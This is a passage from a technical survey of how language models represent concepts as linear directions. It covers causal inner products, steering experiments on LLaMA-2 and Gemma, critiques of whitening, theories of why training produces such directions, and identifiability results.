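⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y  and  v_gender = Σ⁻¹ u_gender

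Other choices of M also satisfy the assumption. In a space of d dimensions, perpendicularity imposes d(d − 1)/2 equations, but a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The d numbers left over form a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, one for each of d separable concepts that span the space. They set the relative lengths of the concepts' directions. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice. Gender and language are perpendicular whatever the values, but other angles change. For example, the step from "king" to "reine" changes both concepts. It is 45 degrees from the gender direction if the two directions have equal length, but about 63 degrees if the language direction is twice as long.

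For the four-word vocabulary, with each matrix written row by row,

Σ = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25]  and  Σ⁻¹ = [4, −4; −4, 8]

Applying Σ⁻¹ to (1, 0) gives (4, −4), a multiple of the vector (1, −1) that steered gender alone. Applying it to (1, 1) gives (0, 4), which steers language alone. The formula isolates each concept exactly here because each combination of gender and language occurs once, so the two are uncorrelated. If we add a fifth word, "lord", at the same point as "king", the formula gives a multiple of (6, −7) for gender, which also moves the language log-odds one unit towards English for every six units it moves the gender log-odds. Real vocabularies are never perfectly balanced, so the formula can isolate concepts only approximately.

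### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. Most concepts came from a standard collection of word analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For every word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats", which had no common direction.

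Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Among the exceptions, the ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, possibly because those two languages have similar capitalisation rules. To the researchers' surprise, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, though the rare-word concept overlapped heavily with many of them. In a second model, Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product still reflected meaning.

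The direction from French to Spanish also worked as a probe. It separated random French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not.

To test steering, the researchers generated contexts with ChatGPT-4 and kept the 15 after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". After "Long live the", a small shift along v_gender made "Queen" the most likely word. Larger shifts made it "queen", and "king" eventually fell out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same shifts eventually made "woman" the most likely word. Throughout, the log-odds of "King" over "king" barely changed.

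The last step of the model is linear in log-odds, so adding a given vector shifts the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount after every context. The 15 contexts are therefore not 15 separate tests of isolation. The experiment tests how the unembedding vectors are arranged, not whether the model's earlier layers use the gender direction.

Constant log-odds also do not guarantee constant probabilities, as some of the same researchers later pointed out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). Their example is the context "He is my", which might continue with "father", "mother" or "friend". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and a push towards the feminine adds 0, 2 and 3 to their scores. The odds of "mother" over "father" rise from 0.2 to about 1.5, but the probability of "mother" falls from 0.1 to 0.08 because "friend" now has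 most of the total.

Their remedy, called dual steering, moves in small steps Δh that satisfy

Cov[u | h] Δh = ε β

where β is a linear probe for the concept, ε is a small number, and Cov[u | h] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. If all words are equally likely, the step is the inverse covariance formula again. Otherwise, likely words count for more, and the direction changes with the context. They prove that this disturbs other concepts as little as possible, provided that the probe measures its concept perfectly and the model's probabilities split cleanly into the concept and everything else. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, dual steering changed the target concept as well as simply adding the probe vector did, and it kept the other probabilities closer to their original values.

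### Categories inside categories

Some concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no list of word pairs turns animals into non-animals. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. It requires that a push towards "animal" leave the odds of "dog" over "cat" unchanged. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, after the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one. This common value also gives the vector a definite length.

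The same reasoning applies to subcategories. Moving towards "animal" should not favour mammals over birds, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

The researchers tested this in Gemma-2B on 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words. The remaining words had nearly the predicted dot product with that vector, while random words had a dot product near zero. Steering from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. But the mammal–reptile shifts had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual word pairs did move.

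*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player". Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that the method defines a category only by its members and leaves out attributes such as having feathers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds a similar coarse-to-fine arrangement in word2vec, an older and much simpler model of word meaning, and argues that the arrangement need not come from exact right angles. None of these hierarchies is causal, since being a mammal does not cause something to be an animal.

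### Right angles that appear anyway

The change of coordinates in these experiments, called whitening, multiplies the unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) so that they spread out equally in all directions. Golechha and colleagues argue that this makes almost everything look perpendicular, whether or not the model has learned anything.

Their clearest case is a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, where whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose three tokens have perpendicular unit vectors a, b and c, and an invented category "blegg" contains all three, while its subcategory "lant" contains only the first. With the lengths the theory prescribes, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. The theory predicts that the "blegg" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the two. This holds even though the categories are meaningless,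 because the dot product of the "blegg" vector with itself and its dot product with the "lant" vector are both 1/3.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately. But random directions are already almost perpendicular in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles for categories made of random objects, for joy and sadness, and for animals in an untrained unembedding matrix.

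Right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned separate concepts. The theory represents the contrast between joy and sadness as the difference of two vectors and doesn't require the vectors to be opposites, so the result for that pair is less damaging than it looks. The criticism doesn't affect the other main finding of the LLaMA-2 experiments, because whitening doesn't explain why a pair like actor/actress lines up with a direction computed from other pairs.

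The paper on hierarchies includes two controls for this problem. One replaces a category's true parent with a random one, and the right angle disappears. Lee and colleagues point out that this is nearly automatic. If r is the random parent's vector and c is the vector of an unrelated child, then c · r is close to zero, so (c − r) · r is close to −|r|², which is never zero. The other control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words and fits the parent and child vectors to separately chosen samples of their words. The right angles remain in the real model and disappear in the shuffled one. This control is more informative, but it mainly tests whether a vector fitted to some animal words also fits the rest, so it is stronger evidence for an animal direction than for any particular angle.

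### Later tests of the inner product

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the method to 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three multilingual models. It found stable directions that were largely separable under the causal inner product, though some structured dependencies remained. This extends the original result to more languages, but the evidence again consists mostly of near-zero inner products, which are open to the whitening criticism.

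Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, addressed that criticism more directly. They reused the 27 concepts in 17 models to test whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another. As a control, they built fake covariance matrices with the same amounts of variance in random directions. Whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases with the real matrix and in 51.0% with the fake ones. For this purpose, the directions in the covariance matrix carried no useful information about meaning.

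The same experiments produced a result that fits the theory better. In the four models tested, differences between unembedding vectors tended to lie in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot. Differences between activations, recorded as the models read the words, tended towards directions where it varies little. Random directions show the same tendency as the activation differences, but concepts showed it more strongly in 13 of the 17 models. The formula v = Σ⁻¹u predicts this contrast, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance part of a vector and enlarges the low-variance part. In the four-word example, the reading vector (1, 0) has 72% of its squared length along the high-variance axis, while the steering vector (1, −1) has only 5%. However, many other formulas would produce the same tendency.

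### Which transformations are allowed

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, attribute such disagreements to a missing part of the hypothesis. They argue that a claim about representations should specify which transformations only change the description. These transformations form a group that acts on the vectors. For example, "gender and language are perpendicular" remains true after a rotation or uniform scaling, but an arbitrary invertible matrix can make it false. "These three directions lie in a common plane" remains true under any invertible matrix, so it is a stronger claim about the model.

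When a matrix transforms the activations, it transforms steering vectors in the same way, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the matrix's inverse transpose to keep giving the same readings. Moving the four words to the corners of a square changed the angle between the reading vector and the steering vector from 45 degrees to zero, while their dot product stayed at 1. Researchers often compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, but without a justified inner product, this number depends on the choice of coordinates.

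Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a trained model are facts about its particular set of weights, but say that researchers must check whether the angles recur across training runs before drawing any wider conclusion. Where researchers measure the angles also matters. Inside an attention head, an invertible change to the query vectors can be cancelled by a change to the key vectors, so angles there have no fixed meaning. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there. Yao and colleagues see the dispute over whitening as a precise question about which inner product supports the claim that concepts are perpendicular.

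### What "causal" means here

Lee and colleagues call this the causal version of the linear representation hypothesis, but its only causal links run from the context to a concept and from the concept to the next word, so no concept causes another. Separability is also symmetric, so the theory doesn't distinguish a world where smoking causes cancer from one where cancer causes smoking.

Suppose each note at a hospital ends in one of four single-token codes, which record whether the patient smokes and whether they have cancer. Every combination has a code, so smoking and cancer are causally separable, and the theory predicts isolation for them as it does for gender and language.

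The definitions also imply that if smoking and cancer both have exact unembedding directions, and these are not parallel, the vectors for the four codes must form a parallelogram, as the four royal words did. Each code's score is then the sum of one part for smoking and one for cancer, so the two are statistically independent among the codes, whatever the context. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients smoke, and 30 of these have cancer, compared with 8 of the 800 non-smokers. If the notes don't mention smoking, a good model should predict the codes in these proportions. A parallelogram prevents this because it gives smokers and non-smokers the same chance of cancer. In a model that predicts well, at least one of the two concepts must therefore fail to meet the definition.

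The steering definition alone is more permissive. It requires only that the odds of cancer stay fixed among smokers and, separately, among non-smokers. If a push made the model nearly certain that the patient smokes while keeping both sets of odds fixed, the overall probability of cancer would rise from 0.038 to 0.15. The change would then propagate to cancer by the amount that evidence of smoking warrants. The definition in the paper on hierarchies rules this out by requiring the overall probability of every separable concept to stay the same.

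These theorems cover one next-word prediction at a time. Over a longer text, steering can also affect later predictions through the words the model writes. If steering makes the model write "smoker", that word becomes part of the input when the model later predicts a diagnosis, and the probability of cancer can rise even if steering changed nothing else.

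## Why training might turn parts of the world into separate directions

The theory of Park, Choe and Veitch defines what it means for a concept to be a direction, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. One reason may be that gradient descent, which reduces a network's error by adjusting its numbers in many small steps, makes all the word pairs that differ in the same concept differ along the same direction. Another may be that a network that tracks several hidden parts of the world needs far fewer dimensions if each part has its own subspace. A rival explanation attributes the directions to how often words appear together, without reference to causes.

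### Hidden concepts behind the next word

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified language in which each word has a yes or no value for every concept, such as royal, feminine and French. A context fixes some of these values, and the probabilities of the rest depend on the fixed ones. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" but leaves gender open. A graph records which concepts depend on each other. The proofs use undirected graphs, in which a concept is independent of all the others once we know its neighbours, but the theory also covers directed graphs like those of a structural causal model.

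The network is only the last step of a transformer, as in Park and colleagues' theory. f(d) is the final activation for context d, and g(c) is the unembedding vector for word c. Training can set each vector freely, as if it were an entry in a table.

The first theorem concerns the odds between paired words. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the network gives every pair the same log-odds, namely those of gender overall:

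f(d) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = f(d) · (g(woman) − g(man)) = log [P(feminine) / P(masculine)]

The two difference vectors then have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so their projections onto the span of the context vectors are equal, though the difference vectors may still differ outside that span.

Independent concepts satisfy this condition. If gender is independent of royalty and language, a context that reveals either one doesn't change the odds of a feminine word, so a network with the correct probabilities gives the same log-odds in every such context. But the condition also covers words that the context rules out, such as "roi" and "reine" when the next word must be English, and correct probabilities don't determine the odds between two impossible words. Also, if both genders are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so the difference vectors vanish within that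 space and have no direction there.

Smoking and cancer are statistically dependent, so the odds that a patient smokes change once the context mentions cancer. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues require a concept's log-odds to be correct only in contexts that fix all its neighbours. They prove that, within the space these contexts span, the concept's difference vectors lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions, where k is the number of neighbours. The proof uses one vector for each combination of the neighbours' values, because each combination can give the concept different odds.

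In a directed graph, a variable's neighbours are its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Cheryl's potassium deficiency has two neighbours, the banana and the migraine, so it gets at most four dimensions. The banana has one neighbour, so it gets at most two. The limit is useful only for concepts with few neighbours. With 12 neighbours, the limit is 4,096 dimensions, as many as the whole activation space of LLaMA-2 7B.

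### What gradient descent adds

Real concepts rarely have the same log-odds in every context, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't need this. Some contexts settle the gender of the next word. In a feminine context, "king" has probability zero, but a softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the odds of "queen" over "king" upwards. In a masculine context, it keeps pushing them down. If v = g(queen) − g(king), and w_F and w_M are the vectors for a feminine and a masculine context, this part of the training loss is roughly

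exp(−v · w_F) + exp(v · w_M)

This is a hidden classification task in which v must separate the two contexts. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of w_F to v and subtracts a multiple of w_M. The difference between "woman" and "man" may start out pointing in another direction, but training updates it with the same two vectors. The loss approaches zero only as the differences grow without limit, so their starting values eventually have a negligible effect on their direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that all the differences for a concept end up pointing in the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

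That proof holds the context vectors fixed. If they are trained too, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length, v also lines up with w_F − w_M. Gender can then be read and steered along the same direction, without changing the inner product. This may be why the ordinary dot product worked better in LLaMA-2 than Park and colleagues expected. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly meet the starting condition. But both proofs cover only one concept at a time, in contexts that reveal nothing else, and use a simplified loss.

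### Straight directions from random graphs

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random directed graphs of three to seven concepts. They set each concept's probability given its causes to a random value between 0.3 and 0.7. They then hid some concepts in each example and trained the network to predict the full list. For each concept, the differences between paired word vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences between paired context vectors had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, and the two kinds of difference were almost as well aligned with each other.

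Most of these results held under harder conditions. With ten concepts and at most 50 of the 1,024 possible patterns of hidden entries, the cosines were still 0.97 for words and 0.95 for contexts. Removing many combinations of concepts from the language lowered the cosines more, to 0.90 for words and 0.55 for contexts with 12 concepts. Different concepts usually had nearly perpendicular directions, whether or not the graph linked them.

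These results seem to conflict with the example of the hospital codes, where exact directions for smoking and cancer forced the two to be independent. But nearly exact directions don't. Suppose each of the four codes has three coordinates:

- 10 if the patient smokes, otherwise −10
- 10 if the patient has cancer, otherwise −10
- 1 if the patient has both or neither, otherwise −1

The difference between smoker and non-smoker is (20, 0, 2) among cancer patients and (20, 0, −2) among the others, and these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Yet an activation of about (−0.005, −0.158, 0.715) gives the four codes their correct proportions, with cancer in 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. The dependence between smoking and cancer comes entirely from the third coordinate, which is small in both difference vectors.

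The same reasoning suggests why the graph mattered so little in the simulations. When only a concept's causes are known, its log-odds are never larger than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When the context fixes the concept, the correct log-odds are infinite, and odds of just a thousand to one already require log-odds of 6.9. These extreme cases therefore dominate the difference vectors, and they are the same for every graph. For example, a context in which the patient smokes rules out both codes for non-smokers under any graph.

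This mechanism therefore predicts a clean direction for smoking and another for cancer whether smoking causes cancer, cancer causes smoking, or neither causes the other. The model could still encode which variable causes the other in small deviations from straightness, or in how earlier layers compute an activation from the text, which the theory leaves out.

In LLaMA-2, the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. One test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". The difference between the two sentences' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.042 with the difference between the two words' vectors, compared with 0.011 for words from other pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is messier than their model and that abstract concepts may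 need more than one dimension.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

In Jiang and colleagues' language, a context either fixes a concept or leaves it open, but real text often gives evidence gradually. To predict well, a model then has to keep a probability for each possible state of the world and update it with every token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers store these probabilities linearly, using hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step.

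One example repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point should give each step a probability of one third. After reading 0 and then 1, the reader knows that a random bit comes next. After reading 1 and then 0, the next step is equally likely to be "emit 0" or "emit 1". In both cases the next token has a 50% chance of being 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second.

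In general, if η is the list of the reader's current probabilities, Bayes's rule gives the new list after token x:

η′ = η T(x) / sum of the entries of η T(x)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a system in state i emits x and moves to state j.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs a reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its 64-dimensional final activations. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

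A second process shows that a transformer can store more than it needs for the next token. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between beliefs in the transformer matched those between the correct beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, while the distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of 0.31. The regression needed activations from all the layers because the final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

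### Separate parts in separate subspaces

A belief about the whole world quickly becomes too large to store as the world gains parts. If the world has five parts with three states each, there are 243 joint states, and a belief about them has 242 free dimensions because the probabilities must add up to one. Separate beliefs about the five parts need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) work out when the smaller version is enough and test which version transformers learn.

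They define the predictive vector as everything that the past reveals about the future. For a hidden Markov model, this is the belief η. The parts, which they call factors, are conditionally independent if the update for each token splits into separate updates:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which here means that once the reader has seen the token, the belief about each factor updates separately. If the beliefs were independent before the token, they remain independent after it, so the joint belief can be recovered from the separate ones. For example, if a patient smokes with probability 0.2 and independently speaks French with probability 0.7, the patient is a French-speaking smoker with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A network can therefore represent the two beliefs in perpendicular subspaces without losing information.

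In the experiment, five hidden processes each emitted a symbol at every step, and the researchers encoded each combination of symbols as one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only these tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one combined five symbols. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in its activations. The theory predicts 10 dimensions for separate beliefs about each process and 135 for a joint belief about all five. A larger transformer with 480 dimensions, enough for the whole joint belief, also tended to represent the processes separately.

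A linear regression could recover the belief about each factor, and the two main dimensions of each factor's subspace became nearly perpendicular to those of the other factors. The separation began in the input token embeddings, before the first layer. Two older kinds of recurrent network also tended to separate the factors, though less sharply.

This experiment is in one respect easier than the one with 36 belief states, because each belief about a factor corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for that factor's next symbol. The subspaces therefore needn't contain anything beyond next-token predictions. The probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, which the last step of a transformer can produce by adding contributions from separate subspaces.

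### Factors that influence one another

Conditionally independent factors can still be causally related. In another experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which the symbols from earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. The activations again shrank to about ten dimensions. Shai and colleagues note that the theory covers any directed acyclic graph of such dependencies. Two factors can therefore have perpendicular subspaces even if one causes the other.

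But the influence in this chain passes through the emitted symbols, and the visible token reveals all of them. If one hidden state directly influences another, the update generally doesn't split. In the hospital example, a network that hasn't yet read anything about a patient should give smoking a probability of 0.2 and cancer 0.038. Keeping those beliefs separate would imply that 7.6 patients in 1,000 both smoke and have cancer, but the true number is 30. Perpendicular subspaces therefore lose information when one hidden state directly influences another, which is the case where researchers would most like to find a causal link.

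A third experiment tested what transformers do when separate beliefs are not enough. The researchers replaced each token with a random one with a probability that they varied from 0.1% to 50%. Each token is then evidence about either all five factors or none, and because a reader can't tell which, the beliefs about different factors become correlated. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded and the predictions improved.

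Transformers therefore seem to start with separate subspaces even when this makes their predictions worse. If large language models do the same, two separate directions could mean that the parts of the world they represent are independent, influence each other in ways the text reveals, or are related in a way the model has not yet learned.

There is much less evidence that pretrained language models store beliefs in this way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in the activations of such models. Only one group of directions had evidence from both prediction and intervention that it represented a belief. According to the paper, several directions can form the same shape because each responds to a different range of contexts, even if none of them represents a probability.

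### Directions from word counts

The rival explanation is based on the statistics of language and doesn't assume hidden concepts or beliefs. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts with older models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These vectors roughly reproduce a table of scores that compare how often each pair appears together with how often it would by chance.

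Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The following vectors have exactly these scores as their dot products:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| spring | (1, 0) |
| summer | (0, 1) |
| autumn | (−1, 0) |
| winter | (0, −1) |

The seasons form a circle in the right order because the score for each pair depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues prove that the same happens for any set of words evenly spaced on a cycle, and that the vectors' main components are sine and cosine waves. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year by combining several waves, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them. The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations inside large language models.

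Steering is also harder when a model represents a concept along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that pushing activations in a straight line across the circle of weekdays makes the model's prediction jump between days that are not next to each other.

Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often 25,000 words appear together in Wikipedia and deleted the 144 of its 625 million entries that pair two months. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

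Their explanation is a hidden variable t, the time of year, that changes the probability of each seasonal word:

P(word i | t) = P(word i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the time of year when word i is most common, and g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Karkada and colleagues build on earlier work that derives parallelograms like the one for "king" and "queen" in a similar way, from binary hidden variables that are only weakly correlated.

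The word-count explanation is therefore compatible with a real common cause, since winter makes people ski. But the pair counts for "banana" and "migraine" are the same in all three worlds that fit Cheryl's observed frequencies, so a model that learned only from such counts would learn the same word vectors in each world, even though the causal arrows differ.

### Common facts and rare ones

If directions come from word counts, they should be clearer for words that often appear together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they estimated one linear map from the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the activation that produces the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so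 that the model would give a different subject's answer, and counted how often it did.

The success rate of these edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Edits worked at least 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion, and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. In the models that Merullo and colleagues could follow through training, relations above the threshold had good linear maps even early on.

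The clearest exception was the relation between a star and its constellation. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 84% of the time after five examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. These pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore answer correctly about a relation without having a good linear map for it. The study doesn't show that frequency causes linearity, because the researchers didn't vary the frequencies, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Still, frequency helps explain why some concepts become linear and others don't, a question that Jiang and colleagues leave open.

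Word counts also account for much of what linear probes find about places and dates. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of fixed word vectors explained about half the variation in places' coordinates and people's years of death. Fixed vectors for specific places and people, which tell apart those with the same name, reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for years of death. These scores matched one mid-sized language model on each task, though language models did better overall. When the researchers left whole continents or historical periods out of the probe's training data, no representation they tested generalised well.

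The spelling of a place's name carries some information about its location. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the letters of place names alone accounted for half to two-thirds of the R² that earlier probes had achieved on Llama-2 for places worldwide and in the United States. But the probes also recovered 63 to 77% of the variation that spelling left unexplained.

### Telling the explanations apart

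*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brings the theory of beliefs closer to real language. A language model generated ordinary-looking documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents, without labels for the active direction.

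A linear regression recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction from the transformer's activations with an R² of 0.49. Its top prediction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who also knew how the steered model behaved. The average activations for the eight states partly formed a ring, and the true order fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders. In a control, the text used the same eight directions, but each change could lead to any of the other seven. The activations of the transformer trained on this text did not fit the ring's order especially well.

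The control shows that the ring came from how the hidden state changed over time, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on word counts. When states follow one another around a ring, words typical of neighbouring states appear near each other more often, so Karkada and colleagues' theory also predicts a ring.

A test that separates the explanations has to keep the pair counts the same while changing the causes. Suppose that on half of all days Cheryl chooses whether to eat a banana, and on the other half a colleague decides by tossing a coin. Her diary records who decided, whether she ate a banana and whether she had a migraine. She eats a banana on half of each kind of day. The chances of a migraine are:

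| World | She chose a banana | She chose none | Colleague gave her one | Colleague gave her none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden deficiency causes both | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Bananas cause migraines | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |

In the second world, Cheryl tends to choose bananas on days when she is less prone to migraines, which hides the effect of bananas on migraines. In both diaries, she has a migraine on half the days with a banana and half the days without one, and a banana and a migraine occur together on 30% of all days. Every pair of entries is equally common in both diaries, so a theory based on pair counts predicts the same vectors for both.

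Suppose we train one transformer on each diary and push its activations towards "banana" on a day when the colleague decides. If the push changes whether the model represents the day as a banana day, and later layers compute the consequences, the predicted probability of a migraine should be about 50% in the first transformer and 70% in the second. If the push works only through the association between the two words, the probability should be about 60% in both, because 60% of all banana days have a migraine.

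A difference between the two transformers would be evidence against an explanation based on pairs of words, but not against one based on larger combinations of words, because each diary states the results of the colleague's coin tosses. We could rule out the second explanation only if a transformer correctly answered a question about an intervention that the training text never describes.

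## What training fixes and what it leaves undetermined

Suppose a model that reads hospital notes stores two numbers at some layer: s, its log-odds that the patient smokes, and c, its log-odds that the patient has cancer. A second model stores s + c and c instead, and its next layer subtracts c from the sum to recover s. The two models make the same predictions for every note, but raising c alone means moving along (0, 1) in the first model and along (1, 1) in the second. A third model could store s and c + s², then subtract s² in its next layer. It would also make the same predictions, but no linear probe could recover c exactly from the stored values.

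A quantity is identifiable if it is the same in every model that fits the data perfectly. Often it is the same only up to a class of transformations, such as changes of scale or invertible linear maps, so an identifiability theorem has to specify the class. In the hospital example, the predictions don't determine the direction for cancer, or even whether that layer has one.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Modulation Models* that two models can agree under every condition in the data but generalise differently to a new one. For a causal model, the new condition could be an intervention.

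### Hidden causes need extra assumptions

In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that data do not identify hidden causes, even independent ones, if the function that turns the causes into data is unrestricted. Suppose smoking s and exercise e are independent and each follow a standard bell curve, and we see only measurements that depend on them, such as heart rate and lung capacity. Then (s + e)/√2 and (s − e)/√2 are also independent and follow standard bell curves. If one function computes the measurements from s and e, another computes the same measurements from this scaled sum and difference, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. The same problem arises with any smooth distribution, because an unrestricted function can stretch it into a bell curve, rotate it and stretch it back.

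Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden causes by adding assumptions. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) sets out the field's programme. One of its assumptions is that a change in the world usually alters only a few causal mechanisms. For example, a smoking ban might halve the variance of s and leave e unchanged. Smoking and exercise would still be independent, but their sum and difference would now have a correlation of −1/3. An analyst who assumes that the true causes stay independent can therefore reject the sum and difference.

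Yi and colleagues show that many theorems in the field rest on comparisons like this one. The comparison uses the log-ratio between a concept's probability density under one condition and its density under another. Two models that fit the data must agree on this ratio for every observation. In their running example, condition a multiplies the density of the concept vector c by exp(f(a) · c), up to a constant, so the log-ratio is

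(f(a) − f(a₀)) · c + constant

With enough different conditions, these linear functions determine c up to a linear map and a shift. Next-token probabilities have a similar exponential form, so linear maps will appear there too.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the causal graph has few arrows. They prove that, under further conditions, each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable. This identifies the true variables, but the function can be nonlinear, so they need not appear as linear directions. They applied the idea to image generators, not language models.

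### Recovering concepts without the graph

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, set a more modest goal of recovering a chosen set of concepts, without the other hidden variables or the causal graph. They assume that an unknown function, which can be highly nonlinear, maps each hidden vector Z to a different observation, such as a picture. A basic concept is a vector a, and its value for an observation is a · Z. If a represents redness, the hidden vectors for all pictures of objects that are red to degree b satisfy a · Z = b, so they lie in a flat slice of the space, called an affine subspace. The vectors for small, dark red objects must also satisfy an equation for size, so they lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace.

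The data consist of one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. A filter for dark red objects keeps each picture with a probability proportional to

exp(−(a · Z − b)² / 2σ²)

so pictures with roughly the right redness are the likeliest to remain. Most recent identifiability theorems require interventions, which here would mean repainting the objects. Filtering is far easier. Anyone can select the hospital notes of smokers, but nobody can make a random half of the patients smoke.

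Filtering works because the squared terms cancel. Suppose one filter favours a redness z near 1, another favours a redness near 0, and both have σ = 1. The log-ratio of a picture's probabilities under the two filters is

−(z − 1)²/2 + z²/2 = z − ½

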